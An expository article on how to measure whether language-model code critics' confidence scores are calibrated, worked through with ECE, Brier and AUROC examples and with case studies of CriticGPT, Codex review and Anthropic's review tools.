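# Calibration of Language Model Critics' Confidence That a Flagged Flaw Is Real

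## What it means for a critic's confidence to be calibrated

A critic is a language model that examines a piece of work, such as a program, an article or a mathematical proof, and reports specific flaws in it. Each claim that a particular flaw exists is a flag. A verifier has the simpler task of judging whether an output, or one step of it, is correct, without having to name any flaw. Many critics and verifiers also report how confident they are as a number. A reader can take a critic's number as the probability that the flaw exists if the critic is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the flags to which a calibrated critic assigns 80% confidence are real.

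Calibration matters because checking a flag usually costs far more than producing one. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing one reported security flaw takes hours to days. Stenberg leads curl, an open-source data transfer program with billions of installations. The same talk quotes an estimate from the company Contrast Security about an AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost 315 dollars in fees and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing them at half an hour each would cost 128,000 dollars in labour.

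Critics also tend to raise many flags at once. In November 2026, an automated scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). A trustworthy probability on each finding would let whoever sorts them start with those most likely to be real.

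General impressions of report quality are a poor substitute for calibrated confidence, partly because they go out of date. In September 2025, most security reports submitted to curl, by people and machines combined, identified no actual security problem (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Thirteen months later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that AI-assisted reports were typically accurate, though the problems they identified were only sometimes vulnerabilities. The two statements aren't quite comparable, since people disagree over what counts as a real bug, but anyone still relying on the 2025 impression would now reject good reports.

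Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, show where the probability enters the decision. Their team at OpenAI trained an automated code reviewer and wanted it to raise only those findings whose expected benefit exceeds their expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a finding is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct finding saves, $V$ the cost of a person's check and $F$ the damage from a false alarm. The value of showing the finding is then

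$$pS - V - (1-p)F,$$

which is positive when $p > (V+F)/(S+F)$. Suppose a real flaw caught early saves four hours, a check takes three, and a false alarm does no further harm. Checking then pays only for flags with a better than 75% chance of being real. If the critic's $p$ is too high, the person applying this rule will spend time on flags that do not repay it.

### Flag confidence, verdict confidence and severity

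A single review can contain several numbers that look alike but mean different things. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025), a developer guide, defines a report format that separates them. Each finding has a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a priority from 0 to 3. The review as a whole has a verdict on the patch (a proposed change to a program), either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", and a separate confidence score for that verdict.

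Flag confidence is the probability that one particular flaw exists at one particular place. Verdict confidence is the probability that the overall judgement is right, and the two can differ widely. If a patch has three independent flags, each with a 50% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$. A reviewer could therefore be nearly 90% sure that the patch is faulty without being sure of any single fault. A verdict can also be right when the flag is wrong, because the patch contains a bug but the critic flagged a different line. That would be counted as a success in an experiment that scores verdicts, even though a developer who followed the flag would find nothing.

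Most of the research measures confidence in verdicts, which limits what it can show about confidence in individual flags. Test suites and answer keys can check a verdict automatically, but a person usually has to check a flag. Good calibration on verdicts is encouraging, but it does not establish that a critic's flags are calibrated too.

Severity is how much harm the flaw would do if it were real. The curl maintainers first decide whether a report is valid, and only then work with the reporter to rate the problem's severity as low, medium, high or critical. Of the 45 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's email, the scanner had rated one medium and 44 low. Those ratings don't measure how likely any of the 45 is to be real. In the cost formula, severity belongs in $S$, not $p$, so a one-in-five chance of a disastrous flaw can deserve attention before a near-certain spelling mistake. Trębacz and colleagues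 also note that a comment on style can be correct and still not be worth making.

Giving confidence its own field does not guarantee that a model will judge it separately from importance. The prompt in OpenAI's guide asks for a confidence score only for the overall verdict. The output format also includes a score for each finding but doesn't define it, and the script prints that score under the review comment as "Confidence". A model could fill this field with a mixture of how likely the flaw is to be real and how much it matters, and a developer reading the comment could not tell.

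### Where the number comes from

To get a stated confidence, a developer asks the model to write a number beside each flag, either in a phrase such as "80%" or in a field of a structured report. A program then extracts the number, so the method works with any model that produces text. To get a token probability, the developer shows the model the claim, asks whether it is correct, and reads the model's internal probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, compute $P(\text{Yes})/(P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No}))$, so a model with 0.57 on "Yes" and 0.03 on "No" gets a score of 0.95.

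The vocabulary in this area is loose, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin use "verbalized confidence" for both forms. The distinction matters because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model can be well calibrated in one form and badly calibrated in the other. People who use a critic usually see only what it writes, so they depend on its stated confidence.

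### Counting flags without looking at confidence

Four common measures ignore the confidence numbers altogether. Imagine a critic that examines 1,000 functions (self-contained blocks of a program), 90 of which contain a flaw. It raises 100 flags, at most one per function. Of these, 63 are real and 37 are false. Write $TP$ for the real flags, $FP$ for the false ones, $FN$ for the 27 flawed functions that the critic passed over and $TN$ for the 873 sound functions that it left alone. Then

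$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{63}{100} = 0.63, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{63}{90} = 0.70,$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{37}{910} \approx 0.04, \qquad \text{base rate} = \frac{TP+FN}{1000} = 0.09.$$

Precision is the share of flags that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that get a flag. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that get a flag, and the base rate is the share of examined items that have the flaw. If sound functions outnumber flawed ones ten to one, more than a third of the flags can be wrong even with a false positive rate of only 4%. Precision falls further as flaws become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

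Checking every flag is enough to calculate precision. Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing about the flaws that nobody flagged. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall against issues that people had already identified, and acknowledged that such a test cannot show whether a new finding is correct.

### One hundred flags with numbers attached

Now give the same 100 flags their stated confidences.

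| Stated confidence | Flags | Real | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Let $Z$ be the confidence on a flag, and let $Y$ be 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it is not. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a predictor is perfectly calibrated if $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] = Z$, so the share of real flaws among flags with confidence $Z$ equals $Z$. This critic is overconfident because its confidence exceeds that share at every level. On a reliability diagram, which plots the share of real flaws against confidence, all three points would fall below the diagonal.

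Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the gaps into one figure. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and weights each difference by the bin's size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\,\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of flags in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of flags, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of flags in the bin that are real, and $\bar{c}_b$ is their mean confidence. For the 100 flags this gives $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.205$, so the critic's confidence is on average about 20 percentage points too high.

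Overconfidence of 20 points can turn an expected gain into a loss. With a break-even probability of 0.75, the 80 flags at 0.95 and 0.80 seem worth checking, and a person who took those confidences at face value would expect to save 46 hours overall. But only 53 of the 80 flags are real. Checking them all takes 240 hours and saves 212, a net loss of 28 hours.

The Brier score approaches the matter flag by flag. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$:

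$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A real flag at 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the sum and a false one adds 0.9025, so the 15 false flags at the top level do about half of the damage. The total for all 100 flags is 27.2 and the score is 0.272. (An older definition, which some papers still use, doubles every value.)

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest probabilities minimize its expected value. If a flagged flaw has a true probability $p$ of being real and the critic reports $q$, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, so the expected score is lowest only when $q = p$.

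A Brier score of 0.272 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Giving every flag a probability of 0.63, the overall share that are real, yields a score of $0.63 \times 0.37 = 0.233$, which is lower and therefore better. A reader who knew only the critic's track record and ignored its confidence would have had more accurate probabilities than the critic gave.

The obvious fix is to replace each stated confidence with the fraction of flags at that level that are real, so that 0.95 becomes 0.70, 0.80 becomes 0.60 and 0.60 becomes 0.50. Such changes, whether made by formula or by training, are called recalibration. On these flags, ECE drops to zero and the Brier score falls from 0.272 to 0.227. Most of that improvement comes from removing the overconfidence. The recalibrated score is only 0.006 better than the constant guess.

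### Telling real flags from false ones

That small remainder reflects the critic's discrimination, the ability of its confidence to separate real flags from false ones, whatever the absolute level of the numbers. A well-known decomposition makes the split explicit. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives it for proper scoring rules in general:

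$$\text{score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

For the Brier score, reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and observed rate, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated critic. Resolution measures how far the observed rates at the different confidence levels spread around the overall rate. Uncertainty is the score of the constant guess, and the critic can't change it. For the 100 flags, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is $0.045 - 0.006 + 0.233 = 0.272$. Recalibration removes the 0.045. A critic that perfectly separated real flaws from false ones would have a resolution of 0.233, and this critic's resolution is less than 3% of that.

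Lane remarks that the decomposition is most informative when several items share exactly the same probability, which often happens with human forecasters because they use round numbers, but usually not with algorithms. A critic that writes values such as 0.95 or 0.80 will also tend to repeat them, as human forecasters do. Token probabilities vary continuously, so they need to be binned first.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and wager that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the wager wins. With ties counting as half a win,

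$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{real}} > c_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{real}} = c_{\text{false}}).$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every real flag has higher confidence than every false one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 63 real and 37 false flags form 2,331 pairs of one real and one false flag. The real flag has higher confidence in 950 pairs, the false flag has higher confidence in 540, and the two are tied in 841. Ties count as half, so AUROC is $(950 + 420.5)/2331$, or about 0.59.

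Recalibration doesn't change that figure, because the new confidences of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 keep the flags in the same order. The new confidences are calibrated, but they help with few decisions. They affect which flags are worth checking only when the break-even probability is between 0.50 and 0.70. Below that range every flag is worth checking, and above it none is.

Half of all the flags are tied at a confidence of 0.95, so even the strictest available threshold accepts 15 of the 37 false ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this bunching saturation and found it in token probabilities from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when it judged its own answers to trivia questions. So many scores clustered near the top that no threshold could accept a reasonable share of the correct answers without also accepting 24% of the wrong ones.

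The discrimination a critic needs depends on its use, but can be high. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that answers factual questions with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. In the published studies the paper reviewed, AUROCs for realistic factual questions clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. These results are for answers, not flags, but the same arithmetic applies to flags, so hiding low-confidence ones to spare the reader false alarms also hides real flaws.

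*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why adjusting the number cannot help with this. It splits the expected squared error of an adjusted score into noise in the outcome, information missing from the score, and error in the mapping from score to probability. Recalibration can reduce only the mapping error. In the paper's example, a model gives every answer 0.9, and 80% are correct. The wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. Lowering 0.9 to 0.8 makes the calibration perfect but cuts the squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16, while a reader who checked the units could have picked out every mistake. Much of the 0.227 that remains in the 100-flag case may also come from missing information. A bug is normally either in the program or not, so little of that error need be due to chance, and running the code might remove a good deal of it.

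### Weaknesses of ECE

Papers on calibration report ECE more often than any other figure, but ECE can be low even when a critic's confidence doesn't help separate real flaws from false ones. A constant guess of 0.63 on the 100 flags has an ECE of exactly zero, because 63% of them are real, but its AUROC is only 0.5. Any system that gives every flag the base rate, meaning the overall share of flags that are real, will get the same result. A milder version of this problem arises when accuracy is high, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) observes. For example, a critic with 97% precision could give every flag a confidence of 0.99 and have an ECE of 0.02.

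The result also depends on the binning. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes a bin in which half the predictions are at 0.35 and half at 0.65, while the true rate for all of them is 0.5. The errors cancel, so the bin adds nothing to the result even though every prediction in it is off by 0.15. Narrower bins would expose the error. For the 100 flags, merging all three bins into one doesn't change the result, because all three gaps have the same sign. The mean confidence is 0.835 and the precision is 0.63, so the gap is still 0.205. If a critic were overconfident about some flags and underconfident about others, merging bins could cancel some of the error, and two papers using different bins could report different values for the same critic.

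Narrower bins hold fewer flags, so their observed rates are less certain. The 20 flags at 0.60 have an observed rate of 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.11, so the gap of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. The gap of 0.25 at the top confidence level, with 50 flags and a standard error of 0.06, is too large to attribute easily to chance. Lane notes that the measured ECE of the same model tends to fall as the test set grows, which makes comparisons between studies of different sizes unreliable. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared form of ECE is consistent without some assumption about the data, so a better estimator cannot entirely remove the problem.

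ECE can also understate errors about rare events. Suppose a critic gives every line of a program a 0.001 chance of being faulty when the true rate is 0.01. Its estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but its ECE is only 0.009. Lane lists this dependence on the scale of the probabilities among seven drawbacks of ECE.

For these reasons, an ECE is best read alongside a Brier score, the Brier score of a constant guess, and an AUROC. All of them need the same two inputs for each flag: a confidence and a finding on whether the flaw was real. Developers seldom publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. A project that wants to know how often its critic is right when it reports 0.95 confidence will generally have to keep its own record.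 At curl's rate of hours to days per report, checking even 100 flags takes substantial work.

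## Code reviewers: from CriticGPT to deployed systems that filter by confidence

CriticGPT, a code critic that OpenAI described in June 2024, is an early example of a model trained specifically to point out flaws. Later reviewers perform better, but CriticGPT's developers already had to decide which flags to keep. They used a score that is easy to mistake for a confidence.

### How CriticGPT worked

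In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. Given a question and ChatGPT's answer in code, CriticGPT flags flaws by quoting passages of the answer and commenting on what is wrong with each.

To get training code with known flaws, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors used an earlier critic to test the bugs, and tried to make sure that it missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the code they had altered, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions.

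Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the inserted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, and whether it contained at least one nitpick (a trivial complaint) or at least one fake problem, which the paper calls a hallucinated bug. They also rated its overall quality relative to the other critiques. A reward model, which assigns scores to text, learned to predict these overall rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored higher.

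The team also used the reward model after training, in a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. A program forces CriticGPT to begin by quoting a passage of the code, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two with the highest reward scores, forces each to quote a further passage, and samples four continuations of each. Four rounds produce $4 + 3 \times 8 = 28$ candidate critiques. The program then chooses the one with the highest value of

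$$r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward score, $h$ is the number of highlighted passages and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage. Take a critique with two highlights and a reward of 1.0, and another with five highlights and a reward of 0.4. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins. With a larger bonus CriticGPT catches more bugs and also makes more spurious claims.

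### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

Both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to write critiques caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and less to their limited knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs. On a second set of bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a person had already noticed, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

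CriticGPT and ChatGPT also produced many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than people did. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, but its developers still called the absolute rate "quite high". Models that hallucinated more bugs tended to catch more real ones.

Contractors who used CriticGPT started from its comments, often deleted some, and less often added their own. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with a rate of nitpicks and hallucinations between the two. Other contractors preferred these joint critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time. However, OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem.

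Raters recorded whether each critique contained at least one fake problem, so the hallucination rate applies to whole critiques and exceeds the share of flags that are false. If a critique has four flags, and each independently has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%.

Another experiment used answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% does not measure CriticGPT's precision, because a real but minor flaw would not have lowered the rating much.

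### Why the reward score is not a probability

A reward score ranks critiques, but a ranking does not determine the probability that a flagged flaw is real. If four critiques of one program score 3, 2, 1 and 0, scores of 13, 12, 11 and 10 would rank them identically, so the ranking doesn't tie any particular score to an 80% chance that the flaw is real. Raters were told to judge each critique's quality relative to the others on the screen, so the best of four poor critiques could get top marks.

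The score also covers the whole critique, which contains about four flags at CriticGPT's standard setting. McAleese and colleagues compare two critiques. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other makes only two minor complaints. A contractor could reasonably prefer the first, and the reward model would then learn to give the critique with the false flag a higher score. The score also depends on conciseness and comprehensiveness, neither of which indicates whether a particular flaw exists.

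The reward score was somewhat informative, since the team found more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones when they prioritized answers whose critiques had high scores. One could therefore measure how often critiques at each score contain a false flag and fit a formula that converts the score to a probability. That probability would still apply to a whole critique, not to a single flag.

The team also trained models to output the probability that someone had tampered with the code. These probabilities were a poor guide to whether a critic from the same model family could identify the flaw. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

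### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI had put a much stronger reviewer into daily use as part of Codex, its coding agent. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting approval to join a program's main code. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer access to the whole repository and the ability to run code. In a test with GPT-5, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with these additions than when it was given only the changed lines.

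Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall (the share of real flaws flagged) in return for higher precision (the share of flags that are real), because developers stop using a noisy tool. Codex can be instructed to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between. They call their default balance "an opinionated guess" and justify it by the expected benefit of a finding, but do not describe a system that calculates a probability for every comment and compares it with a cutoff.

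There is some evidence that a reviewer without such restraint would raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that they often judged that correct code failed its requirements. More elaborate prompts could make this worse. These verdicts were on whole pieces of code, but a model that rejects correct code has to object to something in it.

OpenAI reports that Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests it had written entirely by itself, and that 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Across OpenAI's own engineering work, authors changed the code in response to 52.7% of comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. In October 2025, Codex was reviewing over 100,000 external pull requests a day.

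### From costs to a threshold

The rule for when to show a finding follows from collecting the terms that contain $p$, the probability that the finding is correct. Let $S$ be the cost that a real finding saves, $V$ the cost of checking any finding, and $F$ the added cost of a false alarm. The expected value of showing the finding is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F = p(S+F) - (V+F).$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

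If a real finding saves 60 minutes, a check takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10 through distraction and lost trust, the confidence threshold for showing a finding is $15/70$, or about 21%. A finding that is probably wrong is therefore worth showing if it is quick to check and the flaw, if real, would waste a lot of time.

With these figures, the expected value of showing a finding that is real with probability $p$ is $60p - 5 - 10(1-p)$, or $70p - 15$ minutes. Suppose an overconfident critic always states a confidence twice the true probability.

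| Stated confidence | True probability | Expected value at face value | Actual expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | +6 minutes | −4.5 minutes |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | +13 minutes | −1 minute |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | +27 minutes | +6 minutes |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | +48 minutes | +16.5 minutes |

A developer who applies the 21% threshold to this critic's numbers will in effect show every finding with a true probability above 10.7%. Showing findings with a stated confidence between 0.21 and 0.43 wastes time on average. Findings above 0.43 are still worth showing, though the benefit is smaller than their stated confidence implies. A developer who knew about the doubling could raise the cutoff to 0.43 without adjusting the critic's numbers.

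The damage from overconfidence therefore depends on the threshold. The example critic in the previous section, with its 100 flags, was overconfident by 20 percentage points, and half the flags in its lowest group were real. This caused a loss of 28 hours at a threshold of 75%, but would not change any decisions at a threshold of 21%.

Raising the cutoff would work only if every flaw wasted the same amount of time. With $V$ and $F$ unchanged, a minor flaw that would waste 10 minutes has a threshold of 75%, while one that would waste ten hours has a threshold of about 2.5%. To apply the rule, a reviewer needs separate estimates of how likely the flaw is to be real and how much it matters.

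The time needed to check a comment is also easy to underestimate. Trębacz and colleagues hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate comments, but even these engineers found it hard to judge code they did not maintain. Trębacz recalled thinking several times that a comment on familiar code was wrong, and discovering only after an hour's investigation that Codex was right. If checking takes 60 minutes and a real finding saves 60, the threshold is 100%, so a comment that takes an hour to check is worth showing only if catching the flaw would save more than an hour.

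The same formula helps explain why OpenAI uses separate reviewers for training and deployment. During training, a reviewer's output goes to an automated process and no person has to check it, so Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for the reviewer to be oversensitive. If $V$ is zero and a false alarm is as bad as losing one minute, the threshold in the 60-minute example falls below 2%. A critic that is useful in training could therefore be intolerable to a developer, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

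### Anthropic's scale from 0 to 100

Anthropic offers a review plugin for Claude Code, its coding tool. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* page, five agents examine a pull request from different angles, and the plugin scores each finding for confidence from 0 to 100. By default, it posts only findings that score 80 or above. The page lists more than 438,000 installs.

The plugin's instructions, reproduced in full in OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-omni-skill code-review*, a third-party copy, define the scale. For each finding, a fresh agent running on Haiku, a small Claude model, receives the pull request, a description of the issue and the project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold its instructions for Claude. The agent must state how confident it is that the issue is real. The rubric, paraphrased, is as follows.

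| Score | Whether the issue is real | Importance and other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A false positive that fails light scrutiny | Or an issue that existed before the change |
| 25 | Possibly real, but the agent could not verify it | If it concerns style, CLAUDE.md does not mention it |
| 50 | Verified as real | Perhaps a nitpick or rare in practice, and not very important |
| 75 | Double-checked and very likely real | Very important for how the code works, or mentioned in CLAUDE.md |
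| 100 | Definitely real | Will happen frequently |

The question is whether an issue is real, but the scale also takes importance into account. A verified nitpick gets 50, while an important issue that is only "very likely" real gets 75, so the issue that is less likely to be real gets the higher score. A definite bug that predates the change gets 0. A definite bug that rarely occurs doesn't fit the description of 100, however certain the agent is.

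Cherny's *Code Review Plugin*, the plugin's README, shortens the middle levels to "real but minor" for 50 and "real and important" for 75, which makes it even clearer that the scale mixes confidence that an issue is real with the issue's importance. The README also describes issues scoring 80 or more as "usually correct" but gives no measured rate.

Even if the agents followed this rubric perfectly, their scores would not be calibrated probabilities. Suppose they verify 100 issues as real and give each a score of 50, and 95 of the issues are in fact real. As estimates of whether an issue is real, the scores would be underconfident by 45 percentage points. If only ten of the 100 issues were worth a developer's time, the same scores would be overconfident by 40 points as estimates of whether a comment is worthwhile. Neither result would mean that the agents had applied the rubric incorrectly.

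The confidence rubric in *PROBE* (2026), a bug-finding benchmark, concerns only whether the bug is real. It includes a warning that a model is almost certainly overconfident if it marks most of its findings "High".

A score that combines likelihood with importance can be a sensible filter, since the value of showing a finding depends on both, but the plugin's scale combines them in a way that the cost formula does not support. For example, a suspected flaw that the agent cannot verify might have a 20% chance of being real and cause a loss of ten hours if it is. If checking it takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, the expected value of showing it is $0.2 \times 610 - 15 = 107$ minutes. Under the rubric it gets about 25, so the plugin discards it.

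The cutoff of 80 also falls between two defined levels, 75 and 100. An agent that used only the five listed scores would post only findings scored 100, and would drop issues that the rubric describes as very important and very likely real. The scale runs from 0 to 100, so an agent can write 85 or 90, but the rubric does not define those values. The number of findings posted then depends on how the model chooses numbers between 75 and 100, which may differ between models.

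The agents' evidence is also limited. They are instructed to leave building the program and checking its types to other tools, so when an agent "double checks" an issue, it mostly rereads the code.

### Checking first and ranking afterwards

In March 2026 Anthropic launched a more thorough and more expensive managed service. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, verify them to remove false positives, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Among pull requests at Anthropic that changed more than 1,000 lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5 issues. Among those that changed fewer than 50 lines, 31% received findings, with an average of 0.5 issues.

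The managed service judges whether a flaw is real separately from how much it matters, while the plugin's scale combines the two. According to Anthropic's documentation, a verification step checks each candidate against the code's actual behaviour, and the service labels the findings that survive as important, nit or pre-existing. A certain but trivial flaw can therefore appear as a nit without being given a lower confidence score, and a bug that predates the change gets its own label instead of a confidence of zero. Each comment explains why Claude flagged the issue and how it verified the problem. A project can also require more evidence, such as a reference to a specific line of source code for any claim about behaviour.

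OpenAI made a similar separation in Codex Security, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities. During the tool's test period, OpenAI reduced the rate of findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90% and the rate of false positives by more than 50%. A single combined score would have hidden the difference between these improvements. Both figures are relative reductions, so they don't show how many false findings remained. Where possible, Codex Security also tests a suspected vulnerability in an isolated copy of the system.

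Testing can add information that a confidence score lacks. A crash on a particular input shows that a flaw is real, which a second reading of the code may not. But Anthropic's service doesn't attach a probability to the findings that pass verification, so its calibration in the strict sense is undefined, and a developer can't tell a finding that barely passed from one that is beyond doubt. The nearest substitute would be a known precision for each type of finding, which a developer could use as the probability that any finding of that type is real.

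### What developers' reactions can show

Anthropic published one figure resembling a precision when it launched the managed service, reporting that its engineers had marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The service's precision would be over 99% if the engineers had checked every finding, but the announcement does not give the share they checked.

The difference could be large. Let $w$ be the share of findings that are wrong, $q$ the share of wrong findings that someone marks as wrong, and $m$ the share of all findings that are wrong and marked so. Then $m = wq$, and

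$$w = \frac{m}{q}.$$

If $m$ is 1% and engineers mark every wrong finding, then 1% are wrong. If they mark one wrong finding in ten, 10% are.

Developers leave most AI comments unanswered. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When an AI agent started the conversation, it ended after the agent's first comment in 85% to 87% of cases. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers: GitHub's Copilot, the coding tool Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, or 6.7%, had received a reply. If Anthropic's engineers marked only 6.7% of wrong findings, 1% marked incorrect could mean that about 15% were wrong. The engineers may well have been more diligent, since they were testing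 their own company's product, but we can't tell from the published figure.

Reactions also depend on whether developers found a comment useful, not just on whether the flaw was real. Anthropic asks users of the managed service to click thumbs up if a finding was useful and thumbs down if it was "wrong or noisy", so a correct but tiresome comment can get the same response as a hallucinated bug. Anthropic uses the totals to tune the reviewer, which should make developers like it more but won't necessarily make it more accurate. OpenAI's figure of 80% positive reactions is also limited as a measure of accuracy, because it covers only the comments that somebody reacted to.

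Code changes are a more demanding test because the developer has to do some work, but valid comments often lead to no change. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined review tools that run on GitHub and found that developers acted on between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of valid human comments. Treating the rate of code changes as precision would imply that more than 80% of each tool's comments were wrong, even though every comment in the calculation was valid.

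To find out why comments remain unresolved, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that a developer had replied to but not marked as resolved. The developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them. In another 112, the code was as the developer intended, and the suggestion was incorrect in only 67 (14%). In others, the comment raised a valid point that the developer had put off or judged an acceptable compromise.

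Errors also occur in the other direction. A developer may make a harmless change because it is quicker than arguing. In Anthropic's managed service, users dismiss a finding without changing the code by resolving its thread, so a study that counted resolved threads as accepted would record these rejections as successes. How a comment is presented also matters. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the strongest predictor of a resolved comment was a ready-made code suggestion.

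The resulting figures vary enormously with the outcome that researchers count.

| Source | Outcome counted | Rate for AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 72.9% (Copilot), 67.2% (Cursor), 54.8% (Codex) |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author addresses the comment with a code change | 52.7% (Codex) |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code enters the merged program | 16.6% |
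| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | A valid comment leads to a code change | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| Anthropic | An engineer marks the finding as incorrect | Under 1% |

These rates come from different tools and projects, so they cannot be compared as estimates of precision. A tool can also have both a low rate of complaints and a low rate of action. For reviews that Claude Code started on open-source projects before the managed service existed, Zhong and colleagues found that 22.5% of conversations led to related code changes and 7.3% went beyond a single comment. For most of the comments, developers left no evidence of whether the comments were right.

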